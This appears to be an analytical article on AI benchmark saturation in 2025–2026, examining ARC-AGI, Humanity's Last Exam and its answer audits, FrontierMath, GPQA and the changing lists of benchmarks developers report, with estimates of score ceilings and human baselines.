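The labels matter less to whether the benchmark can still rank the leading models. With 55 semi-private games, one game is worth 1.8 points, so GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2 are little more than one game apart. Models below them score far lower. Inkling 2 Small solved 81.7% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scored 2.55% on the games, and the newest DeepSeek model scored 78.1% on the puzzles and 5.81% on the games. Part of this gap may come from the harness, but the games clearly separate models that look fairly close on the puzzles.

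### ARC Prize on AGI and the next version

OpenAI announced at Astra's launch that the model had saturated ARC-AGI-3. Its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later say AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. ARC Prize agreed that Astra had cleared the benchmark's bar and called the result a major milestone, but Mike Knoop, one of its founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

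This could look like moving the goalposts, since Chollet had said in the spring that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. Semafor's headline, *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, went further than he did. ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. In its 2025 announcement, it also set a different condition for AGI, that nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Saturating three benchmarks would not meet that condition if ARC Prize could still design a fourth that models fail.

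The condition has its own weakness, which is that it sets no limit on how long the search for such tasks can go on. But ARC Prize gives specific reasons for caution about ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and a clear end, and the same moves always lead to the same outcome, while much of the real world doesn't work that way.

ARC Prize is considering what the next generation of benchmarks should test, including open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Its September post gives no name or date for a new version. A benchmark for self-improvement would need a new kind of human baseline, because a random member of the public who can learn a simple game in a few minutes cannot be expected to improve an AI system.

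## Humanity's Last Exam: questions at the limit of academic knowledge

Unlike ARC-AGI, Humanity's Last Exam tests knowledge that very few people have. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI released the exam in January 2025. They kept only questions that leading AI models got wrong.

One question describes a small oval bone near a hummingbird's tail and asks how many paired tendons it supports. Another asks for a translation of a Roman-era tombstone inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient Syrian script. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, biology and medicine 11%, computer science 10%, physics 9% and chemistry 7%. The rest covers engineering, the humanities and other subjects.

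About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options. The others require a short exact answer, such as a number. Roughly 14% of all questions include an image, and many published scores exclude them.

The model being tested outputs its reasoning, a final answer and a confidence estimate. A second model compares the answer with the official one and accepts equivalent forms, such as a fraction instead of a decimal. The benchmark's makers used OpenAI's o3-mini as the grader in their own runs.

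### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. Most of the writers were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. CAIS and Scale AI offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a co-author of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Nature, 2026), which describes the selection in stages.

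A contributor first submitted a question with its answer and a detailed solution, and several leading models then tried to answer it. An exact-answer question failed if any model gave the official answer. A multiple-choice question could pass even if a model occasionally guessed correctly, as long as the models did worse on average than random guessing. The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this check. Contributors could alter a question and try again, so there were probably far fewer than 70,000 different questions.

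Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field then suggested improvements, and each question received one to three reviews. This left about 6,000 candidates, and the organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set from these. Reviewers did not have to fully verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, according to the original paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*.

Scale AI reported at the time that the first public version had 3,000 questions. The makers then paid the public to find mistakes and removed questions that a web search could easily answer. They looked for questions that a model got right with a search tool and wrong without one, then checked each by hand. Scale AI's results page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, dates the final set of 2,500 questions to 3 April 2025. The makers keep a separate private set to check whether models do suspiciously well on the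 public questions.

### What the filter does to scores and to errors

The first scores were low: 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 8.0% for o1. But Scale AI had used these four models to filter the questions, so their scores mostly reflect how often a model gets a question right after failing it once. The Nature paper acknowledges that the low scores are partly by design and warns against drawing strong conclusions from small changes near zero.

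This also makes progress measured from o1's score look a little faster than it was. A new model exactly as capable as o1, but not used in the filter, would have failed somewhat different questions and so would have scored above 8%.

Worse, the filter favoured questions with wrong official answers. It removed an easy question if the models' answers matched the official one, so an easy question with a wrong official answer stayed because the models' correct answers counted as failures.

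A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer, and that the models almost never gave that same wrong answer. Nearly all of these 3,500 would pass the filter and make up 27% of the 13,000 that got through, so the filter would multiply the error rate by more than five. Careful review could lower it again, but five minutes is a short time to check a research-level solution.

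### The audits of the answers

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published the first large audit in July 2025. It covered the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. An AI agent called Crow looked for published evidence on each question, and independent experts also took part (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed literature contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

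The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller, checked set of these questions. People have often applied the 30% error rate to the whole exam, but the audit covered only an eighth of it. Conflict with the published literature also doesn't quite prove an answer wrong, because some contributors drew on unpublished research.

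*Humanity's Last Exam* reports that in the exam makers' own later reviews, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers overall and about 18% in a subset on biology, chemistry and health. When one objection was enough to count an answer as disputed, the 18% rose to 25%. So FutureHouse and the makers may disagree more about how many experts it takes to reject an answer than about the questions themselves.

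The most thorough audit came from Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the problem, official answer and written solution for all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each part, several models attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba's experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions without changes.

When a question looked faulty but fixable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections that kept its original purpose. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 stayed "uncertain", often because nobody available had the right expertise or because the experts could not agree.

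One faulty question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. Test-takers had to give the acceptance rate when both models are the same. The official answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that graphics processors introduce tiny rounding differences. In theory, identical models assign every word the same probability, so the rate is exactly 1. A chemistry question was also faulty, because its molecular masses made its equation impossible to satisfy.

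Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the written solution, which plays no part in scoring, and others fixed notation. The revisions therefore don't mean that 46% of the exam had wrong answers. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. In the table, "changed questions" are those whose problem or official answer changed.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
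|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points on the whole exam. Since the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about 26% of the text-only exam. Most other models' gains give the same share.

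They also offer some support for the idea that the filter let in easy questions with wrong answers. If 26% of the questions changed, Grok 4.1 scored about 24% on the unchanged questions and 43% on the changed ones after correction. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 31% and 47%. Weaker models did much better on the corrected questions, as one would expect if those questions had passed the filter only because of their faults. Another possible reason is that Zhai and colleagues consulted models' answers while making corrections, which may have pulled the new official answers towards the answers models tend to give. Some of the unchanged questions are probably faulty too, which would lower scores on them.

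The faults in the original exam lowered every score by roughly 8 to 12 points but did not change the models' ranking, so the exam was more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how much they knew.

Mistakes in the exam also made models look more overconfident than they were. A model that claims 90% confidence should be right nine times out of ten, and the exam's calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections, so many of the confident answers that had been marked wrong were correct.

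### Where the ceiling lies

The formula used earlier for MMLU also works here. It depends on the chance that a system that makes no mistakes is still marked correct on a faulty question.

That chance is hard to know, but the Alibaba results allow a rough estimate. On the changed questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20% before the corrections and 50% after them, so the original version gave it 40% of the points it should have received. For DeepSeek V3.2, the share was only 17%. If the same shares apply to a faultless system, it would lose between 15.6 and 21.6 points on the changed questions.

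The 689 uncertain questions, 27.6% of the exam, add more doubt, though many may be sound. In engineering and the humanities, for example, the auditors usually could not decide whether an answer was right and rarely declared it wrong.

| Assumption | Points lost | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer that the makers' experts disputed costs a point | 15.4 | about 85% |
| Only the changed questions cost points, and a faultless system keeps 40% of them | 15.6 | about 84% |
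| Only the changed questions cost points, and a faultless system keeps 17% of them | 21.6 | about 78% |
| As in the previous row, but 30% of the uncertain questions also cost a point | 29.9 | about 70% |

The ceiling is therefore probably between 70% and 85%. The lower end is less likely than the middle because the last row applies FutureHouse's error rate to questions in quite different subjects. The estimate also isn't precise to the percentage point, because it combines an error share from the text-only questions with a count of uncertain questions from the whole exam.

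Applying FutureHouse's 30% error estimate to the whole exam would put the ceiling at 70%, but the highest score reported for the full exam is 74.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. One explanation is that 70% is too low, because chemistry and biology had more errors than mathematics, or because some of the disputed answers were right.

The less welcome explanation is that the model reproduced wrong official answers. The questions and answers have been public since early 2025, so a model could have seen them in training or found them online. The total score doesn't show which explanation is right, but the Alibaba audit makes a direct check possible. On questions whose answers the auditors corrected, a model that reasons well should give the corrected answer and lose the point, so a model that often gives the original answer has probably seen it somewhere.

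### The missing human baseline

There seems to be no measurement behind the frequent press claim that human experts score about 90% in their own fields. Neither *Humanity's Last Exam* nor the Nature article, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, gives a human score, although the Nature article describes a "marked gap" between models and the expert human frontier. The number may have come from MMLU, whose expert estimate was 89.8%, but that is a guess.

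The audits make an expert score of 90% hard to believe. If experts dispute about 15% of the official answers, they would presumably answer those questions differently and be marked wrong. A team of specialists who knew everything in their fields would then score about 85%. To reach 90%, they would have to agree with the official answers more often than the makers' own reviewers did.

Real specialists might score far lower. The questions are often much narrower than a field, and an ornithologist who works on bird migration may never have studied a hummingbird's tail. Each question's author knew the answer, but authors chose questions that suited their own knowledge. Nobody knows how well other specialists would do, either under exam conditions or with a week and a library.

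AI systems have very likely overtaken any single human being on this exam. A mathematician who solved every mathematics question, which no living mathematician could do, would earn 41 points. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions in all other subjects would add about 3 more, for a total of 44%, if multiple-choice questions are spread evenly across subjects and have five options. By May 2026 the best model on Scale AI's list had scored 46.4%.

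The forecast's "expert humans" could also mean a team with a specialist for every question. No score exists for such a team, so only a score at the ceiling would safely establish parity with it.

### Scores under different conditions

Published scores for Humanity's Last Exam differ in which questions they cover, whether the model could use tools, and who ran the test. A developer's self-reported score with tools is not directly comparable to an independent score on only the text questions.

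| Model and date | Questions | Tools | Tested by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, early 2025 | Full set | No | CAIS and Scale AI | 8.0% |
| GPT-5, 2025 | Full set | No | CAIS and Scale AI | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, May 2026 | Full set | No | Scale AI | 46.4% |
| o3-mini, early 2025 | Text only | No | CAIS and Scale AI | 13.4% |
| Best model on Scale AI's list, April 2025 | Text only | No | Scale AI | 18.6% |
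| Gemini 3 Pro, February 2026 | Text only | Not stated | Zhai and colleagues | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Text only | Not stated | Not stated | 61.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Artificial Analysis | 53.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Not stated | No | Anthropic | 56.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Not stated | Yes | Anthropic | 64.7% |
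| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Not stated | Yes | Unconfirmed report | 74.2% |

The full-set scores come closest to a consistent series. An encyclopedia article, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces Scale AI's results of 1 May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 46.4%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 44.3%, Meta's Muse Spark with 40.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 36.2%. The best score had risen by 38 points in about sixteen months, and the leading models' scores were still well separated.

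Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) reports a best score of 18.6% on the text-only questions in April 2025. Claude Opus 5.5's 61.4% is more than three times as high but 9 to 24 points below the estimated ceiling, so by this measure models still had room to improve in September.

Two models produced Claude Fable 5's score of 53.3%. Anthropic's safety system blocks certain questions to Fable 5, especially in biology and chemistry, and can pass them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) used this arrangement and ran Fable 5 at its maximum reasoning effort. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on those questions as it does on the rest of the exam, it contributed about 4 of the 53.3 points, and Fable 5 alone would have scored about 49%.

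The 49% score measures what a customer gets from Fable 5 without the fallback. Refusals don't measure the model's knowledge, and it might score above 53.3% if it answered the questions it refuses. As other developers add similar safeguards, scores on biology and chemistry questions will increasingly depend on what developers allow their models to answer.

The Nature paper found that accuracy rose steadily with the length of a model's answer up to about 16,000 tokens, then fell. It concludes that a larger reasoning budget is not always better. The fall could also occur because models write their longest answers to the questions they cannot solve.

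### Why tools complicate the result

Claude Mythos Preview gained about 8 points when it could use tools. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's test report, lists the tools as web search, a tool for opening web pages and a code interpreter. The model could also work through up to 3 million tokens of text, with its notes condensed every 50,000 tokens. Because the comparison also changed how much work the model could do, the 8 points do not measure the effect of the tools alone.

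Some of this help is legitimate, since researchers also run calculations on a computer and look things up in journals. But with tools, the exam tests how well a system finds and uses knowledge, while its makers designed it to test knowledge and reasoning. That is presumably why they removed questions that a web search could answer. They did so with the search tools of early 2025, and a stronger system may now find answers that those tools missed.

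To prevent Mythos Preview from looking up the official answers, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam. Claude Opus 4.6 also read the records of every run for signs that Mythos Preview had found an answer on such a site, and confirmed cases counted as wrong. These precautions are sensible, but Anthropic could block only the sites it knew about. Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers, so one Anthropic model was grading another, whereas CAIS and Scale AI used an OpenAI model. This did not necessarily favour Mythos Preview, but graders can differ on which borderline answers they accept.

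Because the corrections are public, a system that searches the web might find an audit explaining why an official answer is wrong, give the right answer and be marked incorrect.

Scale AI leaves results with tools off its official list, according to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, a competing list set up to collect them. Outsiders therefore can't compare a developer's own score with tools to one from the exam's makers. This weakens the case for relying on the 74.2% reported for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's own documents have yet to confirm. Even if that figure is accurate, it should be compared with Mythos Preview's 64.7%, the last comparable score in the table, rather than Opus 5.5's 61.4%.

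### HLE-Diamond and the corrected subsets

The exam now has several corrected versions. FutureHouse has a set of checked chemistry and biology questions, and Alibaba has a set with 668 accepted questions and 1,143 revised ones. CAIS and Scale AI started HLE-Rolling, which they update with corrections and new questions. Regular updates should make the answers more reliable, but scores from different months may come from different versions of the exam.

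On 22 September 2026 CAIS and Scale AI also launched HLE-Diamond, a fixed set of 1,000 questions from the exam that they describe as refined. The leading scores after the release of GPT-6.2 in November were:

| Model | Developer | Score on HLE-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 80.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 72.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 71.3% |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 44.9% |
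| Muse Wonder | Meta | 39.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 37.3% |

These scores are not comparable with those on the full exam. If CAIS and Scale AI removed faulty questions, scores would rise without any improvement in the models. They would also rise if the remaining questions were easier than average, which can happen unintentionally. Reviewers can confirm an answer more quickly when several strong models independently reach it, so careful checking tends to keep questions that models can solve. Alibaba's 668 accepted questions may have the same bias, because its experts saw the models' attempts before deciding which questions to accept.

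The ceiling of HLE-Diamond should be higher than that of the full exam, though how much higher depends on how many errors remain. If almost none remain, the questions Claude Fable 5.2 misses, nearly a fifth of the total, are mostly its own mistakes. A score of 80% would be suspicious on the full exam, where it would be near or above the ceiling, but on a clean subset it is a good score with room for improvement.

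HLE-Diamond also still separates the leading models. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 8.0 points, and with 1,000 questions the noise in that difference is about 1.9 points. The 0.9-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon could easily be due to chance. For the five best models in the table, the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues is practically zero. Listing only one model per developer lowers the index, but an 8-point lead over the nearest rival would be unusual on a saturated benchmark.

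## The benchmarks reported at one 2025 launch, a year later

The broadest form of the forecast covers all the benchmarks in developers' technical reports. That list keeps changing, so a fair check has to start from the list on one date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), the launch page of 11 December 2025, is convenient because nearly a year of newer models has followed it.

The page opens with a table of ten results and ends with an appendix of forty, from about 25 benchmarks. Buntz chose six for his comparison with rival models: SWE-bench Verified, GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, ARC-AGI-2, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath. Humanity's Last Exam appears only in the appendix, as does MMMLU, the translated version of MMLU, on which GPT-5.2 scored 89.6% and its predecessor 89.5%. OpenAI was still reporting MMMLU scores at the end of 2025, although the test hardly distinguished the two models.

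### GPQA Diamond, AIME and FrontierMath

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Rein and colleagues (2023), who introduced GPQA, reported that specialists scored 65% on the full GPQA set, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with web access and more than half an hour per question.

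GPQA Diamond includes only questions on which specialists agreed with the official answer and most outsiders did not, so the original specialists' scores can't serve as its baseline. OpenAI had other specialists with doctorates take Diamond in 2024, and they scored about 70%. Some official answers may still be wrong, but probably not many, because GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% and so disagreed with only eight of them. There could be more errors if it had memorised some of the wrong answers.

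AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a three-hour contest for strong high-school students. The 2025 benchmark combines that year's two papers, for a total of 30 problems with whole-number answers. A typical contestant solves about a third of a paper. The contestants are not expert mathematicians, so outscoring them is a lower bar than matching the forecast's "expert humans". The answers are reliable, but they were online ten months before GPT-5.2 came out.

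OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-5.2. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports 99%, compared with 96% for the next-best models. Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so the 99% must be an average over several runs, and the lead is about one problem.

FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, contains original mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to research level, and Tier 4 has harder research problems. In 2025 Epoch AI gave eight teams of mathematicians and strong students four and a half hours to work on 23 problems. The average team solved about 19%, and about 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. Those figures are weak evidence of what specialists could do in a month, and no comparable human score exists for Tier 4.

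In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. GPT-5.2's December 2025 scores, 40.3% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 14.6% on Tier 4, are from the uncorrected version.

Some of the later rise therefore comes from the corrections, and a rough calculation gives an upper limit on how much. Suppose that 42% of the problems in each tier were faulty, that GPT-5.2 got no credit for any of them, and that it would have solved the repaired problems as often as the sound ones. Its scores should then have been 40.3/0.58 = 69% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 14.6/0.58 = 25% on Tier 4. Many errors were surely less serious than this assumes, so the true figures lie between the published scores and these.

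In June, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on the corrected Tier 4 in Epoch AI's own tests. The real gain over GPT-5.2 could be as small as 18 points on Tiers 1 to 3, but it is more than 60 points on Tier 4 whatever one assumes about the errors.

GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6% on Tier 4 in September. The percentages in OpenAI's table mostly fit 41 scored problems rather than 43, which would mean that Astra missed one. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra later solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, so Fable 5's 88% is a useful check because its developer has no such connection.

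### The scores then and now

The table below includes the benchmarks in OpenAI's opening list, except for two without later results, and adds Humanity's Last Exam. The first column of scores is for GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version, did slightly better on several tests.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | Best score found since |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.0% | 96 to 97%, August 2026 |
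| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 55.6% | 80.3%, Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| GPQA Diamond | 92.4% | 96.0%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| AIME 2025 | 100% | 100%, no room for a higher score |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | 40.3%, uncorrected problems | 87%, Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 14.6%, uncorrected problems | 97.6%, corrected problems, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 86.2% | 98.5%, ten models, November 2026 |
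| ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9% | 95.8%, GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 45.5% | 74.2%, Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026, unconfirmed |

The pairs show only roughly how far the frontier moved, because harnesses and effort settings changed over the year. In OpenAI's September table, Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, at 65.0%. The 20-point gain up to that date therefore doesn't depend on the unconfirmed report.

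The two benchmarks left out are CharXiv, which asks about charts in scientific papers, and GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. In GDPval, expert judges compare a model's spreadsheets, slides and other documents with those of working professionals in 44 occupations. GPT-5.2 Thinking won 49.8% of the comparisons outright, tied about 21% and lost 29.1%. OpenAI reported the wins and ties together as 70.9% and called the model its first at or above a human expert level. On OpenAI's own evidence, the model had reached human parity on GDPval by the day of the launch.

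### How many have saturated

For each of the nine remaining rows, we can check whether AI systems match humans, how close scores are to the ceiling, and whether the benchmark still separates the leading models.

| Benchmark | Human parity | Near the ceiling | Leaders too close to separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes, inferred | Yes | Yes |
| SWE-bench Pro | Probably, inferred | Probably | No |
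| GPQA Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AIME 2025 | Yes, against students | Yes | Yes |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | Yes, against timed teams | No | Unknown |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | No baseline | Yes | No |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average tester only | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam | No baseline | Possibly | No |

Counting probable cases, models have reached some form of human parity on seven of the nine benchmarks, and seven are near their ceiling. The leading models are too close to separate on five benchmarks, all of them near their ceiling, so these five count as saturated: SWE-bench Verified, GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. At the launch, only AIME was clearly saturated.

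GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath Tier 4 have almost the same top score but very different spreads. The five best GPQA scores in OpenAI's September table run from 96.0% to 93.7%, a difference of four or five questions. GPQA's saturation index, as defined by Akhtar and colleagues, is 0.93, which counts as very high. On Tier 4, the five best scores run from 97.6% to 73.2%, and with 41 problems the index is only 0.18. Epoch AI's declaration is reasonable because no model can score much higher than Astra on Tier 4, but in September its scores still separated the strongest models from other strong ones.

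The count probably overstates how much of the original list has saturated, because newer results are easiest to find for famous benchmarks, and scores on several less famous ones in the appendix were well below 100%. GPT-5.2 scored 46.3% on Toolathlon and 60.6% on MCP-Atlas, two tests of how well models use software tools. Neither benchmark appears in OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra.

### What developers report now

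OpenAI reported results on roughly 25 benchmarks on the GPT-5.2 page, and on eight of them again when it launched GPT-6 Astra nine months later. Only GPQA Diamond, the two ARC-AGI puzzle sets and BrowseComp, a web-research test, were in much the same form. For FrontierMath, OpenAI reported only the corrected Tier 4, and for Humanity's Last Exam only scores with tools. It reported ScreenSpot-Pro, a screenshot test, without the code interpreter that had helped GPT-5.2. The eighth, MRCR, measures whether a model can find a particular passage in a long text. The texts were up to 256,000 tokens long in 2025 and from 256,000 to a million in 2026.

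All three coding benchmarks and AIME were no longer reported. GDPval was also missing, and an EconoTimes article (2026) about Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 results argued that GDPval's absence left open whether Astra met the standard of economically valuable work in OpenAI's definition of AGI.

The newest announcements overlap even less with the 2025 list of benchmarks. Google presented Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 followed in November. The table compares the 2025 list with the results OpenAI highlighted and with accounts of the other two launches in KultureGeek's *Gemini 4 Carbon* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

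| Subject | OpenAI's list, December 2025 | Highlighted in October and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, SWE-Lancer | FrontierCode 2.0 (OpenAI), FrontierSWE v2 (Anthropic, Google), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (Google) |
| Office and professional work | GDPval | GDPval v2 and Harvey LAB-AA (OpenAI), Agents' Last Exam (OpenAI, Google), AutomationBench (Anthropic, Google) |
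| Science | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (OpenAI, Anthropic), Vals Science Index (OpenAI) |
| Long texts | MRCR, GraphWalks up to 128,000 tokens | GraphWalks from 256,000 to a million tokens (Google) |
| Computer security | None | SEC-bench Pro, ExploitGym, CWE-bench (Google) |
| Robots | None | RoboDojo (Anthropic) |

GraphWalks and GDPval are the only names that appear on both sides, and both tests have changed. Google's version of GraphWalks uses longer texts, and GDPval v2 has longer and more complex assignments. The highlights omit some results. For instance, ARC Prize has published ARC-AGI-2 scores for all three companies' new models, but the companies now choose to advertise other tests.

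Many of the new tests use work tasks instead of exam questions. In Terminal-Bench-Science, a model carries out scientific research on a computer, whereas GPQA is multiple choice. AutomationBench covers business workflows. Harvey LAB-AA consists of legal assignments, and IBTimes UK reports that a model scores zero on the main measure for an assignment if its work contains a serious factual error, such as an invented citation.

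These tests also have comparison problems. OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. According to IBTimes UK, Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over. The same model can have different scores in different companies' tables. GPT-6 Astra has 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science in OpenAI's September table and 68.1% in the figures that Hindustan Times printed for Anthropic's launch.

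Saturation explains some of the replacements. Once a model has scored 100% on AIME 2025, its successor can't score higher. OpenAI dropped the SWE-bench tests because it had found them faulty. The two long-text tests could continue with longer texts. The reason isn't known for tests like Toolathlon. Companies may also prefer tests on which their products do well, although OpenAI published a Humanity's Last Exam result that put GPT-6 Astra nearly 8 points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

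### Why the list in use doesn't saturate

The GPT-5.2 list suggests that a prediction that "current benchmarks will saturate" has a good chance of coming true if "current" means the benchmarks in use on the day of the forecast. The prediction will almost always fail if it means whatever benchmarks developers are citing at the deadline, because they replace saturated tests with harder ones.

Suppose developers report ten benchmarks, each takes two years to saturate, and developers replace each one as soon as it saturates. Every benchmark on today's list will have saturated within two years, but the list will then contain ten new unsaturated benchmarks, on average a year away from saturation. If AI progress became twice as fast, each benchmark would last only one year, but the scores on the list would still be just as far from saturation. Readers can therefore learn little from those scores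 about how fast AI is improving.

Real developers drop tests more slowly than in this example, so some saturated tests stay on the list for a while. In September, GPQA Diamond was saturated but still on the list.

GPT-5.2 scored 73 in December 2025 on the index that Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, scored 57 on the version in use in late October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests, so comparing the two numbers without checking the versions would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's models had got worse.

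Developers can begin replacing a test before they finish it. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives scores of 75 to 79 for the three best models on version 0.1 of its robotics test, a research preview. The company is already adding harder tasks because models from OpenAI and Anthropic can do most of the basic ones.

The set of benchmarks in use could saturate only if test writers ran out of tasks that models fail, or could no longer afford to write them. That had not happened by late 2026. Playtech's *Google dă lovitura cu Gemini 4 Carbon* describes GDPx, a new set of 206 complex tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. Models lost some points because they refused tasks, not because they were unable to do them. When SemiAnalysis left out the tasks on computer security, biology and AI alignment, where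 safeguards often block a model from answering, GPT-6 Astra rose from third place to first.

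## Whether one untuned model can match experts on all four

The record scores on the four benchmarks belong to different models. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest reported score on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-6.2 leads on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and the highest known MMLU score is still o1's, from 2024. On the strictest reading, the forecast requires one general model to match experts on all four without task-specific tuning, so testing it requires scores from a single model.

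### Three models of November 2026

The table covers the newest leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A dash means that no score is known.

| Benchmark | Conditions | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, English | | — | — | — |
| Global MMLU | Tools and effort not stated | 96% | — | — |
| SWE-bench Verified or Pro | | — | — | — |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two attempts, effort not stated | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
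| ARC-AGI-2 | Two attempts, effort not stated | 93.8% | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness | 79% | — | — |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Provider Adapter harness | 97.7% | — | — |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Harness not stated | — | 100.0% | 99.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | With tools, effort not stated | 74.2% | — | — |
| HLE-Diamond | Tools and effort not stated | 80.2% | 72.2% | — |

Mowshowitz lists Fable 5.2's Global MMLU score and its results on both harnesses. These harness results show that the 97.72% on ARC Prize's results page came from the Provider Adapter harness. They also show that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the Standard harness, where the best known score had been GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%.

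Fable's 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam is less certain. It comes from FutureSearch, a forecasting site that attributes it to Anthropic's own evaluations. The site also lists GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%, which fits the results OpenAI published in September, so the Fable figure is probably right too.

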